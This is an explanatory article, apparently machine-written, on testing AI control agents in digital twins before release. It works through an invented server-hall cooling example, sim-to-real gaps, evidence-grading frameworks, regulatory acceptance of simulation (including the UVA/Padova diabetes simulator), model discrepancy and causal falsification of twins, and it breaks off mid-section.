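# Testing AI agents in digital twins before they act on physical systems: what the tests can and cannot guarantee

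## What a digital twin is and how an agent tries actions in it

A digital twin is a computer simulation of one particular physical system, such as an aircraft, a reactor or a building, kept up to date with data from that system. Engineers use twins to estimate conditions that no sensor measures, predict what the system will do next, and decide how to run it. They also use twins to let software agents practice. These agents are programs that choose one action after another in pursuit of a goal. An agent that learns by trial and error makes many errors, which on a real machine can waste energy, break equipment or injure people. The agent therefore tries its actions in the twin, where errors use only computing time, and the operator applies to the real system only those that had acceptable results. This practice, called simulate-then-act, assumes that what worked in the twin will also work on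 the machine, which it may not.

In this invented example, fans and chilled water cool a hall full of servers. All figures for the hall are made up. Every five minutes, an agent sets the fan speed and the water temperature, which makes 288 actions a day. Slower fans and warmer water save electricity but let the servers run hotter. The operator counts a day as failed if the air at any server's inlet exceeds 27 °C at any moment. A conventional controller (the baseline policy) runs the hall today, and the operator has to decide whether to replace it with a learned one (the candidate policy).

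### Model, shadow and twin

The term "digital twin" came out of technology planning at NASA around 2010, and people have used it loosely ever since. The US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), part of a study of research gaps in the field, defines it broadly enough to cover engineering, medicine and climate science. Under this definition, a twin mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a system, "is dynamically updated with data from its physical twin", can predict, and informs decisions of some value. The definition also makes two-way interaction central, with data flowing from the system into the simulation and decisions flowing back. Those decisions may pass through a person, and the loop may be slow, as when engineers update the twin of an aircraft engine after each flight.

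*Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues, 2018) gives a stricter definition, based on whether data flow automatically in each direction between the physical system and its digital copy. In a digital model, neither direction is automatic; *Digital Twin* (Fuller, Fan and colleagues, 2019) gives building plans as an example. In a digital shadow, data flow automatically from the physical system to the copy, but a person has to transfer anything that goes the other way. The 2018 paper uses "digital twin" only when both directions are automatic. For example, if the designers of the server hall left behind an airflow simulation and somebody types in the temperatures by hand, the simulation is a digital model. It becomes a digital shadow if the inlet sensors send it their readings automatically, and a digital twin if it also sets the fans.

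By this standard, the manufacturing literature of 2018 contained few true twins, and the label is still used loosely. Liu and David (2026), in *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid*, note that shadows are often called twins. They also exclude monitoring software, which controls nothing, and ordinary feedback control, which has no model that reflects the system's state, though people sometimes call these twins too. Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*, explain that nuclear plants typically stop at a shadow, with its one-way link, because they deliberately isolate their control systems from outside networks. Their own twin, of a research reactor at Purdue University, has links in both directions. Over a full operating cycle, they demonstrated state estimation and short-term forecasting, but left autonomous control for later evaluation.

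If an engineer reads a shadow's forecasts and then sets the fans by hand, the setup counts as a digital twin under the National Academies' definition but not under Kritzinger's. The wider definition is more useful for testing an agent before release. Such a test is informative because data from this hall, with its own leaks and ageing pumps, have shaped the simulation. The return path can be a technician who installs the approved software. But an agent that consults the twin before every action needs both links to be automatic, and the round trip has to fit inside five minutes.

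### States, actions and rollouts

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through feedback. The agent acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over a sequence of actions. Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*, give the obvious reason for moving this process into a twin, which is that trial and error on a car or a living system is costly and hazardous. The usual mathematical description is a Markov decision process, whose parts look like this in the server hall:

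| Term | Symbol | In the server hall |
|---|---|---|
| State | sₜ | Temperatures, server load, weather and condition of the equipment at step t |
| Action | aₜ | Fan speed and water temperature for the next five minutes |
| Policy | π | The rule that picks aₜ from what the agent observes |
| Transition model | P (real hall), P̂ (twin) | The probability of each possible next state, given the present state and action |
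| Reward | r(sₜ, aₜ) | Minus the electricity used in the step, in kWh |
| Safety penalty | c(sₜ, aₜ) | 1 if any inlet exceeds 27 °C during the step, otherwise 0 |
| Horizon | H | 288 steps for a full day |

The last part of the description is the starting distribution, ρ₀, which gives the probability of a run beginning in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the chilled water takes ten minutes to reach the racks, the state must include the last two water settings for this assumption to hold.

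A rollout is one simulated run of a policy. The simulator starts from some state s₀, the policy picks an action, the simulator draws the next state from P̂, and the cycle repeats H times. The sum of the rewards is the return of that run, and the sum of the penalties is its safety cost. Because weather and server load vary by chance, both sums differ from run to run, so the quantity that training tries to raise is an average:

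J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s₂₈₇, a₂₈₇) ]

E is the average over all the ways a day can go. C(π) is the same expression with c in place of r. Many algorithms also multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. For a day of fixed length, γ can be 1.

Suppose the baseline uses 20 kWh per step, which gives it a return of −5,760 for the day. A candidate that uses 18 kWh per step has a return of −5,184, a saving of 10%. If one inlet stays at 27.3 °C for two consecutive steps that day, the candidate's safety cost is 2 and the day counts as a failure, whatever the return. A safety cost of 1 would also have been a failure.

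J(π) and C(π) are averages under P, which describes the real hall and which nobody knows exactly. Rollouts in the twin estimate Ĵ(π) and Ĉ(π), the same averages under P̂. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what the twin predicts and what the hall does. More rollouts don't narrow this gap, because even a million simulated days would only estimate Ĵ(π) more precisely. Optimisation can widen the gap, because a search for the highest Ĵ(π) can settle on a policy whose score is inflated by errors in P̂. This is called model exploitation.

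The hall has sensors at the inlets and none in most of the air between the racks, so the agent's observations, oₜ, reveal only part of the state, sₜ. *A Probabilistic Graphical Model Foundation for Enabling Predictive Digital Twins at Scale* (Kapteyn, Pretorius and Willcox, 2020) builds this limit into its mathematics. It separates the physical state of an asset, which is usually too complex to model in full, from a digital state, a smaller set of parameters that suffices for the decisions at hand. For the drone in the paper's demonstration, the digital state includes the airframe's geometry and a factor for the stiffness of its material, while the physical state covers any possible structural variation. *Active Digital Twins via Active Inference* (2025) likewise treats the digital state as a probability distribution over the conditions the real system might be in. Formulas that use π(a |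 s), the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, leave out the step of estimating the state from observations.

*Reinforcement Twinning via Twin-Calibrated Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (Mendez, Schena and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of simulated run by where the actions come from. In a factual replay, the twin receives the actions that the real system carried out, and the engineer compares its output with the recorded measurements. In a counterfactual rollout, a candidate policy chooses its own actions in response to simulated observations. Both start from a state that an algorithm reconstructs from the measurements taken just before the run. In the rollouts, every candidate faces the same simulated sensor noise, so that differences in noise do not decide the comparison. The operator wants to rely on the counterfactual rollout, but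 only the replay can be checked against a recording, because there are no measurements of the real system under a policy that has never run on it.

### What "trained with reinforcement learning" can mean

Papers on twins use this phrase for two things. Usually an agent practises inside the twin and learns a policy, which here is the rule that sets the fans. In other work, the learning algorithm builds or corrects the twin itself to produce a better simulator. *A Comprehensive Review of Digital Twin* (2022) lists both uses and gives an example of the second, in which researchers trained an agent to calibrate a physics-based model with uncertain parameters. The agent output a set of parameter values and succeeded when the model's response matched the observed data. In the server hall, a similar agent would adjust the assumed air leakage between racks until the simulated inlet temperatures matched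 yesterday's log, without controlling the fans.

A calibrated simulator and a policy need different evidence when they are tested. The simulator has to agree with measurements, while the policy has to perform well in the real hall, including in states the measurements never covered.

Some systems calibrate the twin and use it to find a policy in the same loop. The algorithm in *Digital Twin Calibration with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks real actions for what they will reveal about the twin's parameters, refits the parameters, and then trains a policy in the updated twin. Mendez and colleagues use data from each real episode to update the twin's parameter estimates, and rollouts in the twin to help choose the policy for the next episode. They tested this on a numerical benchmark, a one-dimensional flow that stands in for a wind farm, and gave the twin equations that no choice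 of parameters could make correct. The twin's predictions of the return were substantially biased, but it supplied a good starting policy, and the search it guided was ahead of an unguided search from the first real trials. When they confined the search too tightly to the region that looked best in the twin, unguided search eventually overtook it. A twin with inaccurate predictions can evidently still help find a good policy, provided real trials decide the final choice. Whether the twin alone can show that a policy is good is a harder question.

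### Before release and before each action

An operator can use the twin at two points, one of which is before the policy runs on the real system. The agent trains on simulated days, and the operator then tests the trained policy on other simulated days. Ten thousand days of practice would take more than 27 years in the real hall. The tests can include events that nobody would deliberately cause on the real system; *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review, mentions disturbances and failure conditions alongside candidate actions. Once the policy is released, it may choose actions without the twin.

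The agent also uses the simulator just before each real action. At 14:00 it draws up several plans for the next hour, each a sequence of 12 actions. The simulator runs all of them from the hall's current state, and the agent carries out the first action of the best plan that stays below 27 °C. At 14:05 it starts again with new measurements. Control engineers have long used this method, called model predictive control, which Feldkamp and colleagues describe as repeated prediction within a limited horizon.

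These uses place different demands on the simulator. A release test must simulate whole days accurately, across all the weather and faults the hall may experience, but it can run overnight. A check before each action must predict only the next hour accurately, starting from conditions the sensors have just measured, but a late result is useless. This is presumably why Theos and colleagues require a nuclear twin to forecast far enough ahead to evaluate a recommendation before anyone acts on it.

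Other simulators are built to test a training pipeline, and their results are not meant to carry over to the real system. In *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, Nan Jiang (2025) describes a conversation about using reinforcement learning to tune a wireless network. Jiang suggested building a simulator first, and a collaborator objected that modelling the reflections of radio beams would be a huge research project in itself. The collaborator had in mind what Jiang calls a "digital twin", a near replica used to train the policy that will later run on the real network. Jiang meant a "vibe simulator", a crude approximation that is easy to build and shows whether the planned pipeline of data collection, training and evaluation works at all. The policy trained in the vibe simulator is discarded, and the final policy learns from real data through the pipeline that the simulator helped to debug.

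The two roles call for opposite treatment of real-world restrictions. If the operator of the server hall will release only logs from the existing controller, a faithful twin still lets the agent experiment freely. A vibe simulator has to reproduce the restriction, because it tests whether an agent can learn enough from such logs. As Jiang concedes, success in a vibe simulator guarantees nothing about the real system, but the simulator can screen out methods that have no chance of working. A simulator that treats the whole hall as one well-mixed room could serve this purpose, although it could not predict whether a particular inlet will stay below 27 °C.

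Jiang defines a digital twin by its fidelity and by what happens to the policy, and does not mention a live data link. A simulator can therefore be a digital twin under Jiang's definition but only a digital model under Kritzinger's.

### What researchers have built

*AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (Liu and David, 2025) reviews 22 studies on training AI systems in digital twins, drawn from literature up to June 2024. In 19 of them, the twin both reads from the physical system and controls it. Of these twins, 16 work autonomously, two work under human supervision, and one issues instructions that people carry out. Of the other three studies, two use digital shadows and one uses a digital model. Eighteen of the 22 studies use reinforcement learning.

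Liu and David's survey found genuine twins in 19 of 22 studies, a much higher share than Kritzinger and colleagues reported, but the two reviews sampled different things. Half of the 22 studies concern communication networks, which were already highly digital, and only two concern manufacturing. The survey also excluded any paper whose twin was missing or unclear, which must have raised the proportion. Its result is therefore a poor guide to how common genuine twins are among systems called digital twins.

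The survey's findings on whether studies update their simulators are more directly relevant to testing. Eleven studies update their simulator automatically, and two do so on demand, when the agent queries conditions the simulator does not cover well. The other nine never update it, and seven of those are among the 19 that the survey classes as twins. Such a twin may receive live data on the machine's current state, but nothing corrects the rules it uses to predict the next state. If the hall's filters clog over a summer, the simulator will start each rollout from the right temperatures but still model the filters as clean.

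Liu and David also found little attention to the sim-to-real gap, and no study that came with its data or a replication package. For quality of reporting, they gave the papers 91% of the possible points for identifying the AI method and 46% for describing the simulation method.

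## Deciding what the virtual test has to show

The operator of the server hall wants to know whether the candidate policy is safe. That can mean at least three things, and a test can settle one of them while leaving the others open:

- The average claim: the average safety cost C(π) stays below a limit, such as 0.5 steps over 27 °C per day.
- The probability claim: a day fails with at most a stated probability, such as 1%.
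- The worst-case claim: no day fails while certain conditions hold, for instance outdoor air up to 35 °C, server load up to 90% and at most one broken fan.

Under a hypothetical policy A, one inlet goes over 27 °C for a single five-minute step every second day. Under a hypothetical policy B, every inlet stays cool for 99 days, and on the hundredth one overheats for 50 steps, or just over four hours. Both policies have an average cost of 0.5 and meet the limit, yet A fails on half of all days and B on 1%. Because a failed day has a cost of at least 1, the share of failed days can't exceed the average cost. A limit of 0.5 therefore guarantees only that no more than half the days fail. A limit of 0.01 would guarantee a failure rate of no more than 1%, but it would also reject policy B, which already meets that rate.

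The probability claim doesn't cover how badly a day fails. A failed day can have up to 288 steps over the limit, so a policy that fails on 1% of days can still average 2.88 steps over the limit per day. An operator who cares about hours of overheating, as well as whether it happens, needs both claims.

A low probability of failure also doesn't mean that failure never happens. A 1% daily failure rate means three or four failed days a year on average, and if days are independent, the chance of a year without any is 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.6%. At one failure in 10,000 days, that chance rises to 96%. Suppose the policy reacts one step too late when a fan seizes on a 35 °C afternoon at 90% load, and that this combination comes up on one day in a million. A test of 10,000 randomly drawn days would have a 99% chance of missing it. The probability claim can still be true despite this flaw, but the worst-case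 claim is false because such a day is within the stated conditions. A single failed run is enough to refute a worst-case claim, but no number of randomly drawn passes can prove it. Proving it takes a mathematical argument that covers every permitted combination of conditions.

The advantage of a worst-case claim is that it doesn't depend on how often each condition occurs. A hotter summer can raise a policy's failure probability, but the worst-case claim still holds as long as the air stays below 35 °C. The claim guarantees nothing outside the conditions it covers, so if those conditions fail to hold on 2% of days, the operator can conclude only that the policy fails on at most 2% of days.

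### From a simulated result to a claim about the hall

All three claims come in two versions, one about days in the twin and one about days in the hall. Testing in the twin supports the first version. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, set out what has to be added to reach the second. They use "sandbox" for any controlled and instrumented environment in which people test an AI system at bounded risk, including simulators, digital twins and supervised trials on real equipment. It has eight parts, which in the server hall might be:

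| Part of the sandbox | In a test of the cooling policy |
|---|---|
| System under test | The candidate policy, in the exact version proposed for release |
| Environment | The twin's simulator, with its weather and server load |
| Boundary | The separation that stops test commands from reaching the real fans |
| Controllable inputs | The weather, loads, delays and faults that the tester can set |
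| Monitoring | Recording of temperatures, commands and their timing |
| Intervention | A means of stopping a run or handing control back to the baseline |
| Evidence record | Logs, software versions, calibration files and random seeds |
| Residual risk | Whatever the test leaves out, such as two fans failing together |

The evidence record affects which claims a test can support. In one of the paper's examples, a robot gripper handles a load on a test stand. If the gripper's calibration file is missing, even a complete log of contact forces cannot support a claim about safe contact.

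In this framework, a test result describes only the runs that the tester carried out. Getting from that result to a claim about deployment takes six kinds of assumption. Fidelity assumptions concern the physics and signals that the simulator represents, such as hot air leaking back between racks. Coverage assumptions concern the events that the runs included. Observability assumptions concern the states that the monitors cannot detect, such as a hot spot between two sensors. Containment assumptions bound the harm that the test itself can do, and transfer assumptions give the reason to expect the hall to behave as the twin did. Governance assumptions settle who reviews the record and how it is used in the decision. If these assumptions are written down, engineers can look for the one that was false when the policy fails in the hall.

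Singh and colleagues then grade the evidence on 15 dimensions, among them timing, realism of the physical plant, fault injection and sim-to-real transfer. The grades are Strong, Moderate, Weak and Absent, and unclear evidence counts as Absent. For a deployment claim D, the rule is:

L(D) = the lowest grade e(d) among all dimensions d in Rel(D)

Rel(D) is the set of necessary dimensions, those whose failure would by itself invalidate the argument for D. If nobody has compared the twin's predictions with the real hall, the evidence for transfer is Absent, so support for the claim is Absent too, however many simulated days the policy passed. When several dimensions share the lowest grade, all of them have to improve before the cap on support rises.

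The rule is a good way to limit overclaiming, but it doesn't measure safety. Its grades are not probabilities, and a full set of Strong grades would not prove that the evidence is jointly sufficient, as Singh and colleagues point out. The result also depends heavily on which dimensions are considered necessary. They want testers to derive these from the hazards and the applicable standards, and forbid dropping a dimension because its grade is inconvenient, but two careful reviewers could still disagree about which to include. The three researchers also used their own judgement to grade common test environments, and gave none of them Strong for sensing fidelity, plant realism or sim-to-real evidence. Under the rule, a deployment claim that needs any of those three dimensions can reach Moderate at best.

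### The water plant

The paper's industrial-control example concerns SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a physical testbed with real controllers and process instruments on which researchers stage cyberattacks. Suppose a detector spots the attacks on SWaT, and its developer concludes that the detector will protect a different water plant.

Three dimensions are graded Strong. Observability is Strong because the testbed archives traces of the process, which let reviewers see what happened. Containment is Strong because the staged attacks stay inside the testbed, and the third Strong grade is for its realistic network. The claim also depends on two dimensions that are graded Weak. The staged attacks may not resemble a campaign against the target plant, where the attacker's access and the network layout could be different. There is also no evidence that results carry over from one plant to another.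 Singh and colleagues mention a second water testbed, WADI, whose process and attacks differ from SWaT's, to illustrate how much can change between two systems of the same general kind.

The lowest grade is Weak, so support for the claim that the detector protects the target plant is at most Weak. Better logging on SWaT would not change this, nor would fixing only one of the two weak dimensions. The developer can instead narrow the claim to how the detector behaved on SWaT under the recorded attacks. The narrower claim needs no evidence about other plants, but the measurements and attack labels must still be correct. The grades describe a hypothetical test set-up and do not come from a new experiment.

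The argument fails even though SWaT is real hardware, because SWaT is not the target plant. A digital twin of the target plant would address that weakness, but the developer would then have to show that the twin matches the plant during attacks as well as in normal operation.

Another option is to change the claim by adding a guard. In the server hall, a separate cut-out could return control to the baseline whenever an inlet reaches 26 °C. The operator would then need evidence mainly about the cut-out, including how reliable its sensors are, how fast it acts and whether it can override the policy. But if the cut-out reads the same faulty sensor as the policy, both can fail together, and the guard adds little protection.

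### What regulators let simulation replace

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before companies can sell them. Its *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends how companies should justify a simulation they submit as evidence. It builds on V&V 40, a 2018 standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Both separate verification, which checks that the software solves its equations correctly, from validation, which compares its output with the real world. In an FDA webinar of the same title, Pathmanathan (2024) explains that V&V 40 implicitly assumes validation against well-controlled bench tests, and that the FDA's framework extends it to other kinds of evidence, such as results in living subjects or across a population.

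The procedure has nine steps. The company first states a question about the real world, then the model's role in answering it, and then the model risk, which is the possibility that a misleading simulation leads to a wrong decision that causes harm. The question needs to be narrower than "Is the device safe?" Pathmanathan gives the example of whether a device resists fatigue fracture under the worst radial loads expected. A comparable question for the server hall would be whether any inlet exceeds 27 °C when one fan fails at 90% load on a 35 °C afternoon.

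In the next three steps, the company chooses its evidence, sets targets according to the risk, and argues in advance that such evidence would be enough. One target is the number of bench samples, which can range from a single sample to a statistically relevant number. The company collects the evidence only after these steps, then judges whether it was adequate and writes the report. Setting the targets beforehand makes it harder to overstate the results.

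The FDA does not prescribe how credible a model has to be. Its guidance covers only models built from first principles, such as physics, and excludes purely statistical or machine-learned models. For a hybrid, it covers only the first-principles part. Many twins have simulators learned from data, so their developers could use the procedure but could not claim that the guidance endorses that use.

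On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show, in a structured argument called a safety case, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They may use virtual tests, but UN News (2026) reports that the tools must meet strict credibility criteria. A parallel proposal for a global technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), calls for a combination of virtual, track and real-world testing, followed by monitoring after release. Draft guidance for both texts covers confirmatory tests and frameworks for simulation credibility (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

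In the EU's AI Act, a regulatory "sandbox" is a legal arrangement in which companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision, with a plan agreed at the start and a report at the end. Articles 60 and 61, as adopted in 2024, also let providers test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, under an approved plan and generally with participants' informed consent. Singh and colleagues warn against treating sandbox participation as technical validation. High-risk systems still have to go through the Act's conformity assessment, and following an officially listed standard creates a presumption of conformity only for the requirements that standard covers.

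### A simulator in place of animals

The clearest case of a regulator accepting simulation is the artificial pancreas, a system for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies no longer make insulin. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm computes an insulin dose every few minutes, and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death, so the algorithm must be tested before patients use it.

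*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the simulator now known as UVA/Padova, from the universities of Virginia and Padova. It contains 300 virtual subjects, made up of 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each subject is a set of values for the 26 free parameters of a metabolic model, and the sets were chosen to span the variation among real patients. Other models reproduce the errors of three glucose sensors and the behaviour of two insulin pumps. The simulator is not a digital twin, because no data link connects a virtual subject to a living patient, but the regulator still had to decide, as with a digital twin, what a simulated result could stand in for.

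In January 2008, the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical testing of insulin control algorithms. In April it based its permission for a clinical trial on simulated tests alone. Kovatchev and colleagues argue that a large virtual population captures differences between patients better than a small animal trial can. Simulation also allows tests that nobody could run on a person. In one, a faulty pump emptied its whole 300-unit reservoir at full speed. The glucose level of a virtual subject highly sensitive to insulin fell from 110 mg/dl to 70, the usual threshold for low blood sugar, in 37.5 minutes, while a subject with low sensitivity took over two hours to reach that threshold.

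The team had checked the simulator against several kinds of data, including glucose traces from children in a clinical trial and from adults whose blood sugar had been deliberately lowered. For one sensor, they compared simulated errors with those of 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients and found no significant difference. This is useful evidence for the simulator, but the comparison could have missed a real difference.

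They wrote that good simulated performance does not guarantee good performance in people, and that simulation is a prerequisite for clinical trials but no substitute for them. They also thought it premature to speak of FDA approval, since the agency had accepted the simulator only for certain preclinical experiments. Later users have been less careful about this distinction. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026), which tests a reinforcement-learning controller, calls the simulator FDA-approved. It runs its tests on 20 virtual patients in an open-source reimplementation, which the FDA's acceptance of the original does not automatically cover.

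Tests in people soon followed. Kovatchev (2012), in *Diabetes Technology*, dates the first trials to April 2008, but the University of Virginia (2008) reported that its patient tests had been running since late June. April was probably when the trials received permission. Five patients took part at Virginia and three in a parallel study.

In November 2012, the FDA issued guidance on the trials it expected after simulation. The recommendations are not binding, and a developer with enough evidence can argue for skipping a stage. Early studies should involve few patients, usually in a hospital, where a medical team can step in. Later studies move patients to places such as a hotel or a diabetes camp, where staff still monitor them. During these studies, developers should show that the system copes with sensor errors, for example by entering false glucose readings. The pivotal study then tests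 the finished device on its intended users in everyday life, and should compare them with patients who have a sensor and a pump but no controlling algorithm. Wearable systems had their first outpatient trials in October 2011, more than three years after the FDA accepted the simulator.

The simulator had a known gap throughout those years. It left out how a person's response to insulin varies over the day, because Kovatchev and colleagues lacked the data to quantify this variation. In both the 2008 and 2013 versions, the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* (2026). The S2017 version added the daily variation. Until then, an algorithm that overdosed patients only at certain times of day could have passed on all 300 virtual subjects, and researchers would have had to find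 the error in human trials.

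## Measuring how far the twin is from the real system

Engineers look for gaps like this one by comparing a simulator's predictions with measurements of the real system, ideally before testing any policy. Suppose the server hall's operator has a year of readings, logged every five minutes while the baseline controller ran the hall.

### From fitting to a closed loop

The operator first sets aside part of the logs, such as every fourth week, and does not use it until the twin is finished. A calibration algorithm then fits the simulator's parameters to the remaining weeks. A second algorithm, the state observer, estimates the hall's present state from recent readings and settings. *On Reinforcement Learning and Digital Twins for Intelligent Automation* (Cronrath, 2023) counts both among the functions that turn a digital model into a twin. An error in one can offset an error in the other. For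 example, if the observer underestimates the temperature of the air behind the racks, calibration may raise the assumed air leakage to match the high temperature measured at an inlet.

The operator then runs three tests on the held-out weeks:

- One step ahead: the simulator starts from the measured state, receives the recorded action and predicts the readings five minutes later. It then starts again from the next measured state.
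- Full horizon: the simulator receives the state at midnight, and after that only the recorded actions, weather and server load. It runs on its own predictions for all 288 steps.
- Controller in the loop: the baseline's software sets the simulated fans in response to simulated readings, and the operator compares the simulated days with real ones.

A simulator's predictions can be useless even when its error is small. If inlet temperatures usually change by 0.1 °C in five minutes, a simulator whose five-minute predictions are off by 0.15 °C does worse than a forecast of no change. A large log can also yield few independent tests. A year of logs has 105,120 readings per sensor, but the held-out weeks contain only 91 days, so the full-horizon test has at most 91 independent results.

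Joyjeet Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, followed this sequence with a physics simulator of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Singh built the simulator by hand and fitted its motors to recorded torques. Singh then tried 108 combinations of friction and three other constants on eight recorded walking episodes, and froze the best before looking at two held-out episodes. In replays of the recorded joint commands, the simulator's error after one step was 0.09, against 0.16 for a forecast of no change (in units of each measurement's usual spread). After 24 steps, about half a second, it was 0.23 against 0.64. By 100 steps the simulator was worse than the no-change forecast, at 1.04 against 0.69. Singh also let a published walking policy control the simulated robot. The robot fell in 1 of 80 episodes, and its speed error averaged 0.069 m/s, against 0.072 in the recording.

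The simulator therefore failed a two-second replay but passed a test with a controller in the loop, and both results can be right. Recorded commands stay the same when the simulated robot starts to tilt, so small errors accumulate, whereas a controller corrects for them. These corrections can also hide errors in the simulator. If the twin of the server hall underestimates the cooling from the fans, the simulated baseline will run them faster and may still produce the right temperatures. The operator should therefore compare fan speeds and electricity use with the real hall's, as well as temperatures.

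Some mismatches come from the evaluation code rather than the physics. Singh found that the published evaluation code for another simulator of the same robot applied each command one step late, which raised that simulator's one-step error by 55%. The correct alignment of commands and states could be identified because all twelve joint commands in the recording were exactly zero at every reset.

### Wrong parameters and wrong structure

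Calibration can find the best values for the parameters a simulator has, but it cannot add a missing piece of physics. Suppose air leaves the cooling units at 20 °C and warms up on its way to the hottest inlet. The simulator's rule is that it warms by θ/f degrees, where f is the fan speed as a fraction of full speed. The parameter θ depends on the heat of the servers and on how much exhaust air leaks back to the inlets, and the simulator treats it as fixed. In the real hall more air leaks back as the fans slow down, and the rise is 2/f². The baseline has only ever run the fans at 80% to 100%. A least-squares fit to three readings in that range gives θ = 2.28:

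| Fan speed | Real rise (°C) | Simulated rise (°C) | Error (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 2.3 | +0.3 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 2.5 | +0.1 |
| 80% | 3.1 | 2.8 | −0.3 |
| 50% (not in the logs) | 8.0 | 4.6 | −3.4 |

With sensors accurate to 0.3 °C, the fit looks good, and it will also look good on held-out weeks at the same fan speeds. But if a candidate policy slows the fans to 50% to save electricity, the twin will predict 24.6 °C and the hall will reach 28 °C, which is a failure. Using the correct parameter would not help, because an engineer who measured the leakage at full speed would find θ = 2.0, and with that value the twin predicts a rise of only 4.0 °C at 50% fan speed.

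Statisticians call this kind of error model discrepancy. Gardner, Rogers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning model discrepancy*, define it as the mismatch between simulator and observations that remains when the parameters have their true values. Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a term of its own in 2001:

reading(x) = simulator(x, θ) + δ(x) + sensor error

Here x stands for the conditions and settings, and δ(x) is the discrepancy. According to *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (2015), they took δ to be nonzero because every simulator simplifies reality. They modelled it as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves, centred on zero. Without δ, calibration has to account for the whole misfit by changing θ. The lecture slides *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015) give this over-fitting as one reason for including δ.

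With the extra term δ, the logs alone cannot determine θ. In the hall, any value of θ reproduces the logs perfectly if δ(f) = 2/f² − θ/f. Another year of logs would give a more precise estimate of the sum θ/f + δ(f), but would not show how much of it comes from each term. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) describes θ and δ as fundamentally confounded unless the engineer makes assumptions about the form of the error. The engineer's initial assumptions about δ can therefore affect the estimate of θ however much data comes in.

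This matters less for predictions close to the data. Tuo and Wu (2017) explain in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* that the method can give unreasonable parameter values and still predict the physical response fairly robustly. At 85% fan speed, the corrected twin would be accurate whatever the split. Far below 80%, a Gaussian process centred on zero returns towards zero, so the prediction returns to θ/f, which is more than 3 °C too low at half speed.

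Sensor noise can hide the discrepancy as well. An operator who sees errors of 0.3 °C can easily attribute them to the sensors. *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026) reports simulated experiments in which the researchers gave the algorithm the true discrepancy curve. The algorithm still could not determine the settings that describe the curve's size and smoothness, because rather different combinations fitted about equally well.

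Evidence from outside the fit helps. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) notes that experts can narrow the plausible range of θ in advance, and an engineer can also measure it. With θ fixed at 2.0, the twin is exact at full fan speed and 0.6 °C too cool at 80%, which suggests that it is missing something at low fan speeds. The operator can also fit θ separately to different parts of the logs. This gives 2.0 for hours at full speed and 2.5 for hours at 80%, so θ varies with fan speed even though the twin treats it as a constant.

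### What the old controller's logs leave out

The baseline never ran the fans as slowly as 50%, so the logs contain no data on that speed. Logs can also be misleading about actions that do appear in them. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a fleet of cars whose drivers know how old their brake pads are. Hard braking stops a car with new pads but makes one with old pads skid, so drivers with old pads avoid it. The data therefore show hard braking working well, and they don't record the age of the pads. A twin that models the whole fleet correctly would appear to be wrong when compared with these data, while one that assumes all pads are new would match them.

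Brake-pad age is an unmeasured confounder, a factor missing from the data that affects both the choice of action and its outcome. In the hall, unlogged filter cleaning would be a confounder if technicians slowed the fans by hand only after cleaning the filters.

Cornish and colleagues call a twin interventionally correct if, for every sequence of actions and practically every starting state, it gives the right distribution of the outcomes that would follow if that sequence were carried out. It need not predict the outcome of any single run, since chance affects each one. They use a standard result of causal inference to show that even an infinitely large log cannot establish that a twin is interventionally correct without further assumptions. If the logged actions sometimes differ from a given sequence, the logs alone do not determine what that sequence would have done on those occasions,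 because different real systems could produce the same logs but respond differently to the sequence.

One such assumption is that whoever chose the actions used only recorded information, apart from independent chance such as a coin toss. The hall's operator is well placed to meet this assumption, because the baseline is a program and the operator can log everything that program reads. This removes confounding, but the logs still lack actions the baseline never took. Confounding also disappears if the system's next state follows exactly from the recorded history and the action. Cornish and colleagues think this may be reasonable in some low-level engineering settings.

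### Refuting a twin without certifying it

Cornish and colleagues propose looking for cases in which the twin must be wrong, whatever the unmeasured confounders are. Suppose the hall's logs contain many afternoons at 90% load. On 70% of them the fans ran at 80% for an hour, and the inlet temperature at the end averaged 23 °C. Nobody knows what 80% would have done on the other afternoons, so the method assumes the worst in each direction. If temperatures can only lie between 20 and 30 °C, the average under "fans at 80% for an hour" must lie between these limits:

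- lower limit: 0.7 × 23 + 0.3 × 20 = 22.1 °C
- upper limit: 0.7 × 23 + 0.3 × 30 = 25.1 °C

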